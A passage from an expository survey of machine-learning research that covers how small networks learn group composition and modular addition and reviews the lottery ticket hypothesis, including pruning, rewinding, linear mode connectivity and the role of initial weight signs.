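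Stander and colleagues give an idealised neuron as an example. It adds one number for each input permutation, according to a place j.

| Place j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves the object in place 1 to place j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second permutation moves the object in place j to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If j is the same for both, the numbers cancel, and the combined permutation moves the object from place 1 to place 5. Otherwise, the sum is not zero and the object ends up elsewhere. A positive sum activates the neuron, which then lowers the score of every answer that would move the object to place 5. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the 25 combinations of starting place and final place identify any permutation in S₅.

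Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S₅ networks and lowered it by 1–2% in the other two. Stander and colleagues also altered the networks to test their predictions. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons did no harm, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero, because the numbers no longer cancelled. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which does not set negative sums to zero, reduced the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

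Researchers could not settle the dispute from the logits, because the two algorithms can produce the same logits. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) equals the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus one. So a network that multiplies matrices and takes the trace produces the same logits, up to a constant, as one that counts shared cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each side had described part of the structure. The standard representation of S₅ permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, just as the symmetries of a tetrahedron permute its four corners. The neurons use projections of these vectors onto a single direction. For inputs x and y, a neuron computes

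ReLU[bᵀρ(x)v − vᵀρ(y)b′]

where b and b′ are two of the five vectors and v is the direction. Its output weight for the answer z is −bᵀρ(z)b′, and a complete circuit has neurons for all 25 pairs of b and b′. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table can be read as the projections of the five vectors onto v.

This form explains both earlier observations. Each neuron uses only one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Its inputs take one value per coset, because all permutations in a coset move b to the same vector. Wu and colleagues proved that a function on the group with both properties must have this form. Cosets alone do not explain why a neuron has no trivial representation component, which would add a constant to the five numbers so that they no longer summed to zero.

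### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues also wanted a stricter way to compare explanations. They reasoned that understanding a network should let someone guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. From each explanation, they built an idealised version of the network and calculated its margin, the right answer's lead over the others. They then bounded how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds that bound, the real network must be correct. Under their own explanation, the idealised margin is the same for every input, so they need to check only one.

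They applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. For most of the others, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks didn't fit the explanation, for example because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any network.

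That zero does not refute the coset explanation, because turning an informal description into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and the results still appeared to support it. Such experiments can show that an explanation is wrong, but an explanation that passes them has weaker support than it seems to.

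### Which representations win

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that for any finite group, each neuron learns a single irreducible representation with probability one. The proof assumes neurons that square their inputs and training on the group's whole composition table. If the group is commutative, each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the non-trivial representations.

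In S₅, by contrast, networks clearly learn the standard representation more often than another 4 × 4 representation, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. This puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the second representation performs better for the same weight norm, so circuit efficiency should favour it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons matters instead. The smallest set of vectors that the second representation permutes has ten members instead of five, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the representations of S₅, the size of this smallest set is a better predictor of how often networks learn each one than the size of its matrices.

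In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) worked out before training which representations could solve the task. A network that sees only the sign of its inputs can get at most one pair in 60 right, because 60 permutations share each sign. Either the standard representation or its sign-multiplied version can distinguish all the permutations on its own, and no smaller set of representations can. Each occupies 16 of the 120 dimensions available to the embedding.

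Jeong and colleagues trained networks from twenty different sets of starting weights, and the same one of two representations became dominant every time. At the start, about 13% of the embedding lay in each representation's subspace by chance. Raising the other representation's starting share to 15% made it dominant in three of ten runs, and raising it to 18% made it dominant in all five runs tried. The neuron counts of Wu and colleagues might explain the default, but Jeong and colleagues regard it as unexplained. Their twenty runs also all used the same training examples.

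They also restricted networks to the winning subspace from the start. These networks generalised after about 150 steps, compared with 64,050 for ordinary training. Networks restricted to a random subspace of the same size could not fit even their training data. So only a few discrete options are viable in this task, and small differences in the starting weights can determine which one a network uses.

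### One algorithm for all networks?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) applies cosets to modular addition and argues that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all use the same general method. It compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

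Some frequencies give a network exact remainders. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. A prime modulus such as 113 has no such frequencies, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a frequency's circle.

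At frequency 14, for example, the numbers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 form an approximate coset, and a neuron that responds strongly to 17 also responds to the others. Different frequencies group 17 with different numbers, so several frequencies together can identify it.

They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Neurons in the first layer closely fitted the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with these fits did not reduce accuracy over a wide range of training settings. Fitting the deeper layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. With modulus 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not give exact cosets.

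The theory also predicts how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies with equal strength, so that the right answer's logit is m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a 50% chance of a 10% lead, four frequencies are enough for modulus 113, and twelve for a modulus of a million. In the experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli.

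Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, because they learn every available frequency, as the Yale network did when it used all 11. Adding either an embedding or another hidden layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Their theorem shows that a few frequencies give good margins, but not that training should stop at a few, since using all of them gives even better margins.

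The claim that different networks learn a single algorithm is also weaker than it sounds. Any cosine wave is positive on a stretch of neighbouring points, so almost any network of single-frequency ReLU neurons will respond to approximate cosets. The stronger evidence is that each neuron has a single frequency and that the number of frequencies grows as predicted. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but they tested only modular addition.

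### Whether clock and pizza really differ

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from several of the same researchers, questions whether the clock occurs naturally. It examines the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. A pure clock would make these inputs form a circle. If each neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), there are two typical cases. When φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint and fill a disc. When the phases are independent, the inputs depend on cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) separately, and they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

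They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures. Networks with ordinary attention, networks with equal mixing, and networks that simply added the two embeddings all produced discs. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side produced a torus. Even Zhong and colleagues' published clock network had a disc, which captured more than 99% of the variance at the frequency examined.

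The two kinds of transformer still differ, however. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reran the earlier tests, the scores overlapped, but gradient symmetricity still separated most networks with ordinary attention from those with equal mixing. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received a wave in a + b, so the attention had already done some multiplying. The evidence fits a difference of degree better than two separate algorithms.

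The measurements also concern different parts of the network, since the disc describes what enters the neurons and distance irrelevance describes the network's output. The layers in between can hide the difference between a clock and a pizza. In the network of Yip and colleagues, the attention mixed a and b equally, as in a pizza, but the logits fitted the clock formula better because a second wave filled the gaps.

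### The level of description

Researchers have therefore given rival accounts of very similar networks, and in one case of the same published weights, without misreading the data. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. No two networks are the same if the description includes every weight, and all networks that add correctly are the same if it includes only their answers. Universality is an interesting claim only at a level of detail between these extremes, and a description at that level is more convincing if it predicts something that was not built into it, such as a guaranteed accuracy or the number of frequencies.

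The right level also depends on the purpose. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the choice of representations as an open problem, because networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on the algorithm that training found. Clock and pizza networks both compute every sum in the table correctly, so the distinction hardly matters for ordinary use. It matters for predicting what happens when someone deletes all but one of the circles, because only the pizza network then fails on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other.

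## Finding winning tickets by pruning and rewinding

In the modular-addition networks, training selects a few frequencies out of many. A winning ticket involves a different discrete choice, that of which connections to keep. The idea came from the practical puzzle of why training should need a large network if a small one can do the job. A heavily pruned network can keep its accuracy, but when engineers trained the remaining connections from scratch, the small network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than the large one.

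Frankle and Carbin suspected that the starting weights mattered. Earlier experimenters had given the connections that survived pruning new random weights before retraining them. Frankle and Carbin instead reset those connections to the weights they had at the start of training.

### The hypothesis

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that large networks with random starting weights contain winning tickets. To state this formally, let θ₀ be the starting weights, and suppose that the full network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j, with test accuracy a. Now apply a mask m and train m ⊙ θ₀ on the same data, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Suppose this network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask satisfies

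j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the total number of weights. The subnetwork must learn at least as fast, become at least as accurate, and be much smaller. Without the last condition, a mask that keeps every weight would pass. The statement does not specify how much smaller the subnetwork has to be.

The hypothesis is only that such a mask exists. It doesn't provide a way to find one before training, and Frankle and Carbin's method requires training the full network first.

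### Iterative magnitude pruning

Their method, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough.

Suppose a layer has five weights that start at (0.30, −0.10, 0.05, −0.40, 0.20) and end training at (0.90, −0.02, −0.70, −0.50, 0.35). Pruning removes the second weight because it has the smallest final magnitude, which gives the mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Rewinding then resets the remaining weights to their starting values, so the next round starts from (0.30, 0, 0.05, −0.40, 0.20). The third weight survives despite having the smallest starting magnitude because the trained weights determine the mask.

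Each round removes 20% of what is left, so a share of 0.8ⁿ remains after n rounds, which is 51.2% after three rounds, 21.0% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the general formula: if each round removes a share p of what is left, the total share removed after i rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁱ. It defines the winning ticket as the sparsest of these pruned networks that still matches the full network within a chosen margin.

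The procedure takes a lot of computation, because finding a ticket with 3.5% of the weights requires fifteen complete training runs before the ticket itself can be trained. Frankle and Carbin also tried one-shot pruning, which trains the network once and deletes all the unwanted weights together. It found winning tickets too, but the iterative method found smaller ones. For iterative pruning, Frankle and Carbin had more success resetting the weights after every round than continuing from the trained weights and resetting only at the end. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis that explains that the repeated training matters because it produces a new set of small weights for the next round to remove.

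### Results in small networks

In their simplest test, Frankle and Carbin trained Lenet, a network with two hidden layers and about 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured learning speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest, because practitioners would normally stop training there. They pruned the output layer by only 10% per round, so slightly more weights remained than the formula gives.

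| Pruning rounds | Weights left | Share | Compared with the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 136,500 | 51.3% | Faster and more accurate |
| 7 | 56,100 | 21.1% | Stops 38% earlier, the fastest of all |
| 9 | 36,000 | 13.5% | Over 0.3 percentage points more accurate |
| 15 | 9,500 | 3.6% | About the same speed and accuracy |
| 16 | 7,700 | 2.9% | Less accurate |

Moderate pruning therefore improved the network. By the end of training, nearly all the networks had 100% accuracy on the training data, but the tickets were up to 0.35 percentage points more accurate on the test data, so they had generalised better.

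The gains were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Frankle and Carbin used three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Network | Weights | Greatest speed-up (share left) | Greatest accuracy gain (share left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
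| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

All three stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained. Frankle and Carbin also trained these networks with dropout, which alone made them more accurate, and pruning improved them further.

### The reinitialisation control

A ticket might succeed only because pruning found a good arrangement of connections. To test this, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new starting values from the same random distribution. They repeated this three times for each of five tickets at every size.

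With new initial values, Lenet's accuracy fell below that of the full network once 21.1% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the original tickets. Pruning also made these networks learn more slowly rather than faster. With 21% of the weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the same mask with new values, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

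The two networks have the same connections, so the arrangement alone cannot explain the ticket's success. But for Conv-2 and Conv-4, networks with new values kept or improved their accuracy under moderate pruning, so the arrangement may help somewhat by itself.

Frankle and Carbin ruled out some simple explanations of why the original values help. In Lenet's later layers, the surviving connections tended to have large starting values. But drawing new values from the distribution of the survivors' starting values helped very little, and deleting the smallest weights before training did even worse than the control. The ticket's weights also didn't start close to their trained values, since they moved further during training than the deleted weights did.

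The exact starting values are not essential either. Adding random noise with half the standard deviation of the starting values barely changed a ticket's accuracy. Even when the noise had three times their standard deviation, tickets outperformed networks with entirely new starting values.

The control does not show that the original values are better than other random values in general. The mask came from pruning a network trained from those values, so it may suit them better than it suits others. Another set of starting values might do equally well with its own mask.

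### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The hypothesis is about what a subnetwork can do when trained alone. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture, but did not test, that gradient descent on the full network finds a well-initialised subset of the weights and trains it. This would explain why large networks are easier to train, because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Even Lenet has more than 10^59,000 possible subnetworks with 21% of its weights.

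The conjecture could be false even if the hypothesis is true. When a ticket trains alone, all the other weights are zero, but in the full network those weights are active from the first step and affect the gradients of the ticket's weights. The full network could reach its solution by using nearly all its weights and still contain a small subnetwork that would have reached similar accuracy if trained alone.

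Ticket weights move further than others during the full network's training. Frankle and Carbin acknowledge that pruning could explain this difference, because it keeps the weights that end up largest, which favours those that have grown. The finding therefore may not support the conjecture.

Successful pruning experiments also do not confirm the "lottery tickets" explanation that Nanda and colleagues favour for circuits, which relies on an idea like the conjecture.

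### Failures in larger networks

Frankle and Carbin already had trouble with deeper networks. They tested two on CIFAR-10: VGG-19, with 20 million weights, and a 20-layer residual network with 271,000, which they called ResNet-18 but is correctly named ResNet-20. In both, they pruned the smallest weights across all layers together, because pruning every layer at the same rate would turn the smallest layers into bottlenecks. VGG-19's first convolutional layer has only 1,728 weights, while its last has 2.35 million.

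At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the method found no winning tickets in either network, and the original starting values did no better than new ones. At a rate of 0.01, the original values helped again, but the lower rate made ResNet-20 less accurate. Its best tickets reached 89.5%, compared with 90.5% for the full network at the higher rate.

Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, solved part of the problem. With 10,000 steps of warmup to a rate of 0.1, VGG-19 had winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of its weights. With 20,000 steps of warmup to a rate of 0.03, ResNet-20 had winning tickets with 11.8% of its weights, but Frankle and Carbin found no settings that worked for it at 0.1.

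In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues argued that the advantage of starting from the original weight values depends on a low learning rate. They removed 80% of the weights from two networks in one step, then trained the remaining weights on CIFAR-10 from either their original values or new random ones.

| Network | Learning rate | Accuracy, original values | Accuracy, new values |
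|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |

The original values clearly helped only at the lower learning rate, and new values at the higher rate beat original values at the lower one. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the trained weights close to where they started, so the starting values matter more. When they tried structured pruning, which removes whole filters instead of single weights, the original values made no difference at either rate.

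Frankle and Carbin replied that the two groups had tested different amounts of pruning. They agreed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new starting values, but found that the original starting values matter when more weights are removed. With warmup, their tickets worked with up to 98.5% of the weights removed.

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested much larger tasks, training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a transformer on English-to-German translation. They gradually pruned between 50% and 98% of the weights during training, then retrained the surviving connections from their initial values. The retrained networks never matched the original pruned networks. Networks retrained from new random values also fell short, even with twice as many training steps, and the gap grew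 as the networks became sparser.

Gale and colleagues think they could not reproduce the lottery ticket result because of the size of their models and the difficulty of their tasks. Their masks did not come from iterative magnitude pruning, so this was not an exact replication. But Frankle's own group later failed to reproduce the result on ImageNet too. ResNet-50 tickets reset to their original starting values reached 73.7% accuracy, hardly better than the 73.4% they reached with new starting values and well below the full network's 76.1%.

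### Rewinding to an early step

The success of warmup suggested that a high learning rate is harmful only in the first steps of training. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) therefore rewound the surviving weights to their values at an early step k instead of resetting them to their values at step 0.

They revised the hypothesis to match. If the full network reaches accuracy a in T steps, there should be a mask m and a step k much smaller than T such that training from m ⊙ θₖ reaches at least accuracy a in at most T − k further steps, where θₖ is the full network's weights after k steps.

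On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 subnetworks rewound to step 100 of 112,000 exceeded the full network's accuracy without warmup or a lower learning rate. For ResNet-20, rewinding to step 500 was enough. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 could lose 80% of its weights without losing accuracy if the remaining weights were rewound to epoch 6 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Rewinding also improved subnetworks with randomly chosen connections, but they were always less accurate than those found by pruning, so the later starting point does not explain the whole effect.

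Searching for tickets with rewinding still requires training the network repeatedly. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) points out that this defeats the original purpose of making training more efficient. It describes finding equally accurate tickets near initialisation efficiently as an open problem, and proposes a search method that performs as well as rewinding or better.

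### Linear mode connectivity

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) examines the randomness in training to explain why a few steps make such a difference. The examples come in random order and the images are often randomly altered, so two runs from the same starting weights can end with different weights.

Their test trains a network to step k and makes two copies. It then trains both to the end with different random orders and alterations, giving final weights W₁ and W₂. Next it mixes the two sets of weights in various proportions and measures the error E of each mixture. The error barrier is

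max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)], for α between 0 and 1

Suppose both copies have an error of 8%. If the worst mixture has an error of 9%, the barrier is one percentage point. If the worst mixture performs at chance on ten classes, its error is 90% and the barrier is 82 points. Two networks with almost no barrier between them are linearly mode connected, meaning that all the networks on the straight line between them are about equally good. Frankle and colleagues call a network stable from step k if the barrier is below 2 points.

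Only LeNet was stable from step 0. In the larger networks, some mixtures of the two copies did no better than guessing, even though the copies had started from identical weights. But the larger networks all became stable later in training, and the pruned subnetworks did so at least as early as the full ones.

| Network | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| Lenet (MNIST) | step 0 | step 0 |
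| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

The subnetworks in the table are the sparsest that could match the full network from at least one rewinding point, and they matched it only when they were stable. The same was true of the earlier successes, where lowering the learning rate or adding warmup made subnetworks stable from step 0 and they matched the accuracy of their full networks.

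This is strong evidence of a connection but does not prove that instability causes the failures. Stability also does not guarantee full accuracy. When less than 13.4% of ResNet-20's weights remained, its subnetworks became more accurate as they became stable but never matched the full network.

Frankle and colleagues also measured how much pruning a network tolerates when connections are removed at random. Random subnetworks of VGG-16 could match the full network as long as more than 16.8% of the weights remained. This helps explain the result of Liu and colleagues, who kept 20% of the same network's weights, which left little for a special mask or special starting values to improve.

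Linear mode connectivity bears on how smooth training leads to discrete outcomes, because once a network is stable, the remaining randomness no longer affects which linearly connected region it ends in. The randomness still affects the exact weights. Two copies of ResNet-20 that separate at step 2,000 end up more than half as far apart as the distance a network travels during training, yet every mixture of their weights works. However, the regions are separate only along straight lines. Other researchers have found curved paths of nearly constant error between independently trained networks, and Frankle and colleagues expect such paths to exist between theirs too.

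### What remains of the claim about initialisation

The original claim was that a randomly initialized network already contains a subnetwork that can learn the task when trained on its own. A subnetwork rewound to a point after training began does not show this, because its starting weights come partly from training the full network. Frankle and colleagues therefore call such subnetworks "matching" and reserve "winning ticket" for those that start from the weights at step 0.

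The full network has already learned a lot by the rewinding point. ResNet-20's error is about 30% at step 500, compared with 90% for guessing and 8.3% at the end of training, so nearly three quarters of the improvement has taken place. VGG-16 has made about two thirds of its improvement by step 1,000. In both networks, the weights that survive pruning are still two to three times closer to their starting values than to their final ones, so small changes to the weights have produced most of the gain in accuracy.

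A subnetwork may still train well from its random starting weights if the learning rate starts low and rises gradually, which is called warmup. With warmup, a VGG-16 subnetwork with 1.5% of the weights, trained from its step 0 values, reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for the full network. Whether starting values are a winning ticket therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the values.

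Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, show that the starting weights of larger networks do little to determine where training ends up. They made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different regions with an error barrier between them, but the same change later was not. Training can therefore cause instability by magnifying small differences, even when the data order is fixed. Warmup and wider or shallower networks reduced the effect near initialisation but did not eliminate it.

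Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, offer a different explanation of the reinitialisation control. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes. Two networks can therefore learn similar solutions with their neurons in a different order, and a mask made for one will then delete the wrong connections in the other. In their simplest illustration, a network has two interchangeable weights. One set of starting values leads to a solution that uses the first weight, and another leads to one that uses the second. A mask made from the first solution would delete the only weight the second one needs.

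To test this, they trained two full networks from different random weights and matched neurons that responded similarly to the same images. They then reordered the first network's mask accordingly and used it to train the second network. The reordered mask gave better accuracy than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 its advantage grew as more weights were removed. It worked best in wide networks, whose neurons are easier to match.

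So new values often fail because the mask does not fit them, and much of the benefit can be recovered without the original values. Adnan and colleagues also found that a ticket ends in the same linearly connected region as the full network it came from, once they corrected for the way mixing weights weakens the neurons' signals. This suggests that the original values help largely because they lead back to the solution that pruning made the mask for. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-20, neither the original ticket nor the reordered mask worked well from step 0, and both improved with rewinding.

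## What the mask and the initial signs carry

A winning ticket starts as a mask and one real number for each surviving connection. The mask is discrete, and so is the sign of each number. If the mask and the signs are enough for the ticket to train well, the exact magnitudes hardly matter, and each connection can be described at the start as absent, positive or negative.

### Keeping the signs and changing the sizes

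Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested this on the small networks that Frankle and Carbin had used. They found masks by iterative magnitude pruning and then changed the surviving weights' starting values in three ways. They drew new values from the original distribution, shuffled the surviving values within each layer, or set each weight in a layer to α or −α, where α is the standard deviation of the layer's original starting weights.

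All three versions trained worse than the original ticket, but they improved when every weight kept its original sign. With signs kept, the version that used a single magnitude α for all remaining weights performed about as well as the original. A ticket that starts from (0.30, 0, 0.05, −0.40, 0.20) can therefore start from (α, 0, α, −α, α) instead.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can easily change a weight's size but has difficulty moving the weight through zero to the opposite sign. This fits the earlier finding that adding noise with half the standard deviation of the starting values barely harms a ticket. If the values are normally distributed, this noise leaves about 85% of the signs unchanged.

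Zhou and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing the mask, based on each weight's initial value, its final value or both. Keeping the weights that had grown most in size worked as well as keeping those that ended largest, and slightly better in two of the networks. Some rules were opposites, such as keeping the largest or the smallest final weights, and whenever one did better than a random mask, its opposite did worse.

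### Masks that work before training

Many of the weights that magnitude pruning sets to zero were already shrinking during training. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspected that applying a mask partly trains the network.

To test this, they froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero. The networks did worse, except when very few weights remained. They then set to zero only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero during training, and left the rest at their starting values. This matched the standard method under light pruning and beat it under heavy pruning. Doing the reverse, setting to zero only the pruned weights that had moved away from zero, did worse than leaving all the pruned weights at their starting values.

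If a mask achieves part of what training does, it should improve an untrained network. Applying the standard mask to an untrained network raised its accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10%, which is chance level, to nearly 40%. Zhou and colleagues then got much better results with a mask that kept only weights that ended training large and with the same sign as at the start. They call masks that lift an untrained network above chance "supermasks".

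| Network | Supermask, original starting weights | Supermask, signs only | Learned mask, signs only | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 79.3% | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 22.3% | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 23.7% | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 24.0% | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

In the two "signs only" columns, every weight in a layer is −α, 0 or α, apart from a common scaling factor in the learned-mask networks. Discarding the weights' original sizes improved accuracy, so those sizes are mostly noise in an untrained network.

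The supermasks with 86% and 41% accuracy still depend on training, because Zhou and colleagues needed a trained copy of the network to identify the correct starting signs. For the learned masks, they froze the random weights and used gradient descent to adjust each connection's probability of being kept. The masked networks nearly matched ordinarily trained ones, so on these tasks, choosing connections by gradient descent on the same training data can replace almost all of the adjustment of weights.

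### Larger networks have to learn their signs

In the small networks, the initial signs are good enough. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found in *Sign-In to the Lottery* that this is not true of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They pruned it to 10% of its weights with AC/DC, a method that alternates between training the full network and training a pruned one. They then kept the final mask and retrained the remaining weights from several sets of starting values.

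| Starting point for the final mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97% |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94% |
| Random signs and sizes | 70.6% |

The original pruned network reached 74.68% accuracy. Using the final signs recovered all of that accuracy, while using the final sizes barely improved on random values. Masks from two other pruning methods gave similar results.

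About half of the weights changed sign between initialisation and the end of training, so the initial signs predicted the final ones no better than chance. Most of the changes happened in the first ten epochs. This may be one reason ResNet-50 tickets fail when rewound to step 0 but work when rewound to around epoch 5, since by then training has corrected many of the signs.

A sparse network has trouble making these corrections by itself. Gadhikar and colleagues cite an analysis of a single neuron whose output is a·ReLU(wz), where z is the input. Suppose a is negative but should be positive, and w is already positive. Gradient descent pushes a up at a rate proportional to w, and pushes w down at a rate proportional to the size of a. If a is larger in magnitude than w, w reaches zero first. The neuron then outputs nothing, the gradient for a vanishes, and a remains negative. A neuron in the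 full network has more incoming weights, so a is more likely to cross zero while the neuron is still active.

*AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) reports matching evidence from larger networks. Most weights in the final mask had their final sign by the end of the warm-up period, and later sign corrections happened mainly while the full network was training.

### Tickets relearn an old solution

The right signs might help because they lead training back to a solution that the full network has already found. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared tickets with the trained, pruned networks that had supplied their masks. They kept 5% of the weights in LeNet5 on MNIST and 20% in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, they rewound the weights to their values at an early training step.

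LeNet5 tickets started at a distance of 13.6 from the pruned network, compared with 17.5 for new random values. After training, the ResNet-50 tickets were at a distance of 39 from the pruned network, while networks with the same mask and new starting values were at 216. Only the tickets were linearly connected to the pruned network.

Their predictions were also similar. The table gives the ResNet-50 results, including how often each kind of network's prediction for an image differed from that of the original pruned network.

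| Networks | Accuracy of one | Accuracy of five combined | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.7% | 76.3% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new starting values | 71.2% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| Independently trained and pruned | 75.7% | 77.8% | 16.2% |

Combining networks helps when they make different mistakes. Combining five tickets gained only half a percentage point, while combining five independently pruned networks gained more than two, so the tickets mostly made the same mistakes.

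Evci and colleagues also ruled out a stronger learning signal as the explanation for tickets' success. They measured the squared size of the gradient, which estimates how much a small step will lower the loss, and found that it was low for tickets, as for other sparse networks. They conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution. On this view, Zhou and colleagues could change the sizes of the initial weights because keeping their signs left the ticket close enough to return to the same region.

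### The geometry of a mask

That explanation does not show how a mask made at the end of training can be useful near the beginning. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) answer this geometrically in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. A network with three weights is a point in three-dimensional space. The mask (1, 0, 1) confines it to the plane where the second weight is zero. In a real network, a mask likewise confines training to a flat slice of a space with many more dimensions.

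Each trained network lies in a region of networks that are about equally accurate and linearly connected to it. Paul and colleagues propose that a round of pruning succeeds when the new slice passes through this region. Good sparse solutions then exist on the slice, and training may be able to find them.

The experiments pruned ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. In the later rounds, successive solutions were linearly connected if and only if they matched the full network's accuracy. Rewinding to step 0 produced neither connected nor matching solutions. With later rewinding, the network at first stayed inside the linearly connected region when its smallest weights were deleted. In subsequent rounds, the deletion moved it outside, but retraining brought the rewound network back. When pruning failed, the retrained network was also outside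 the region.

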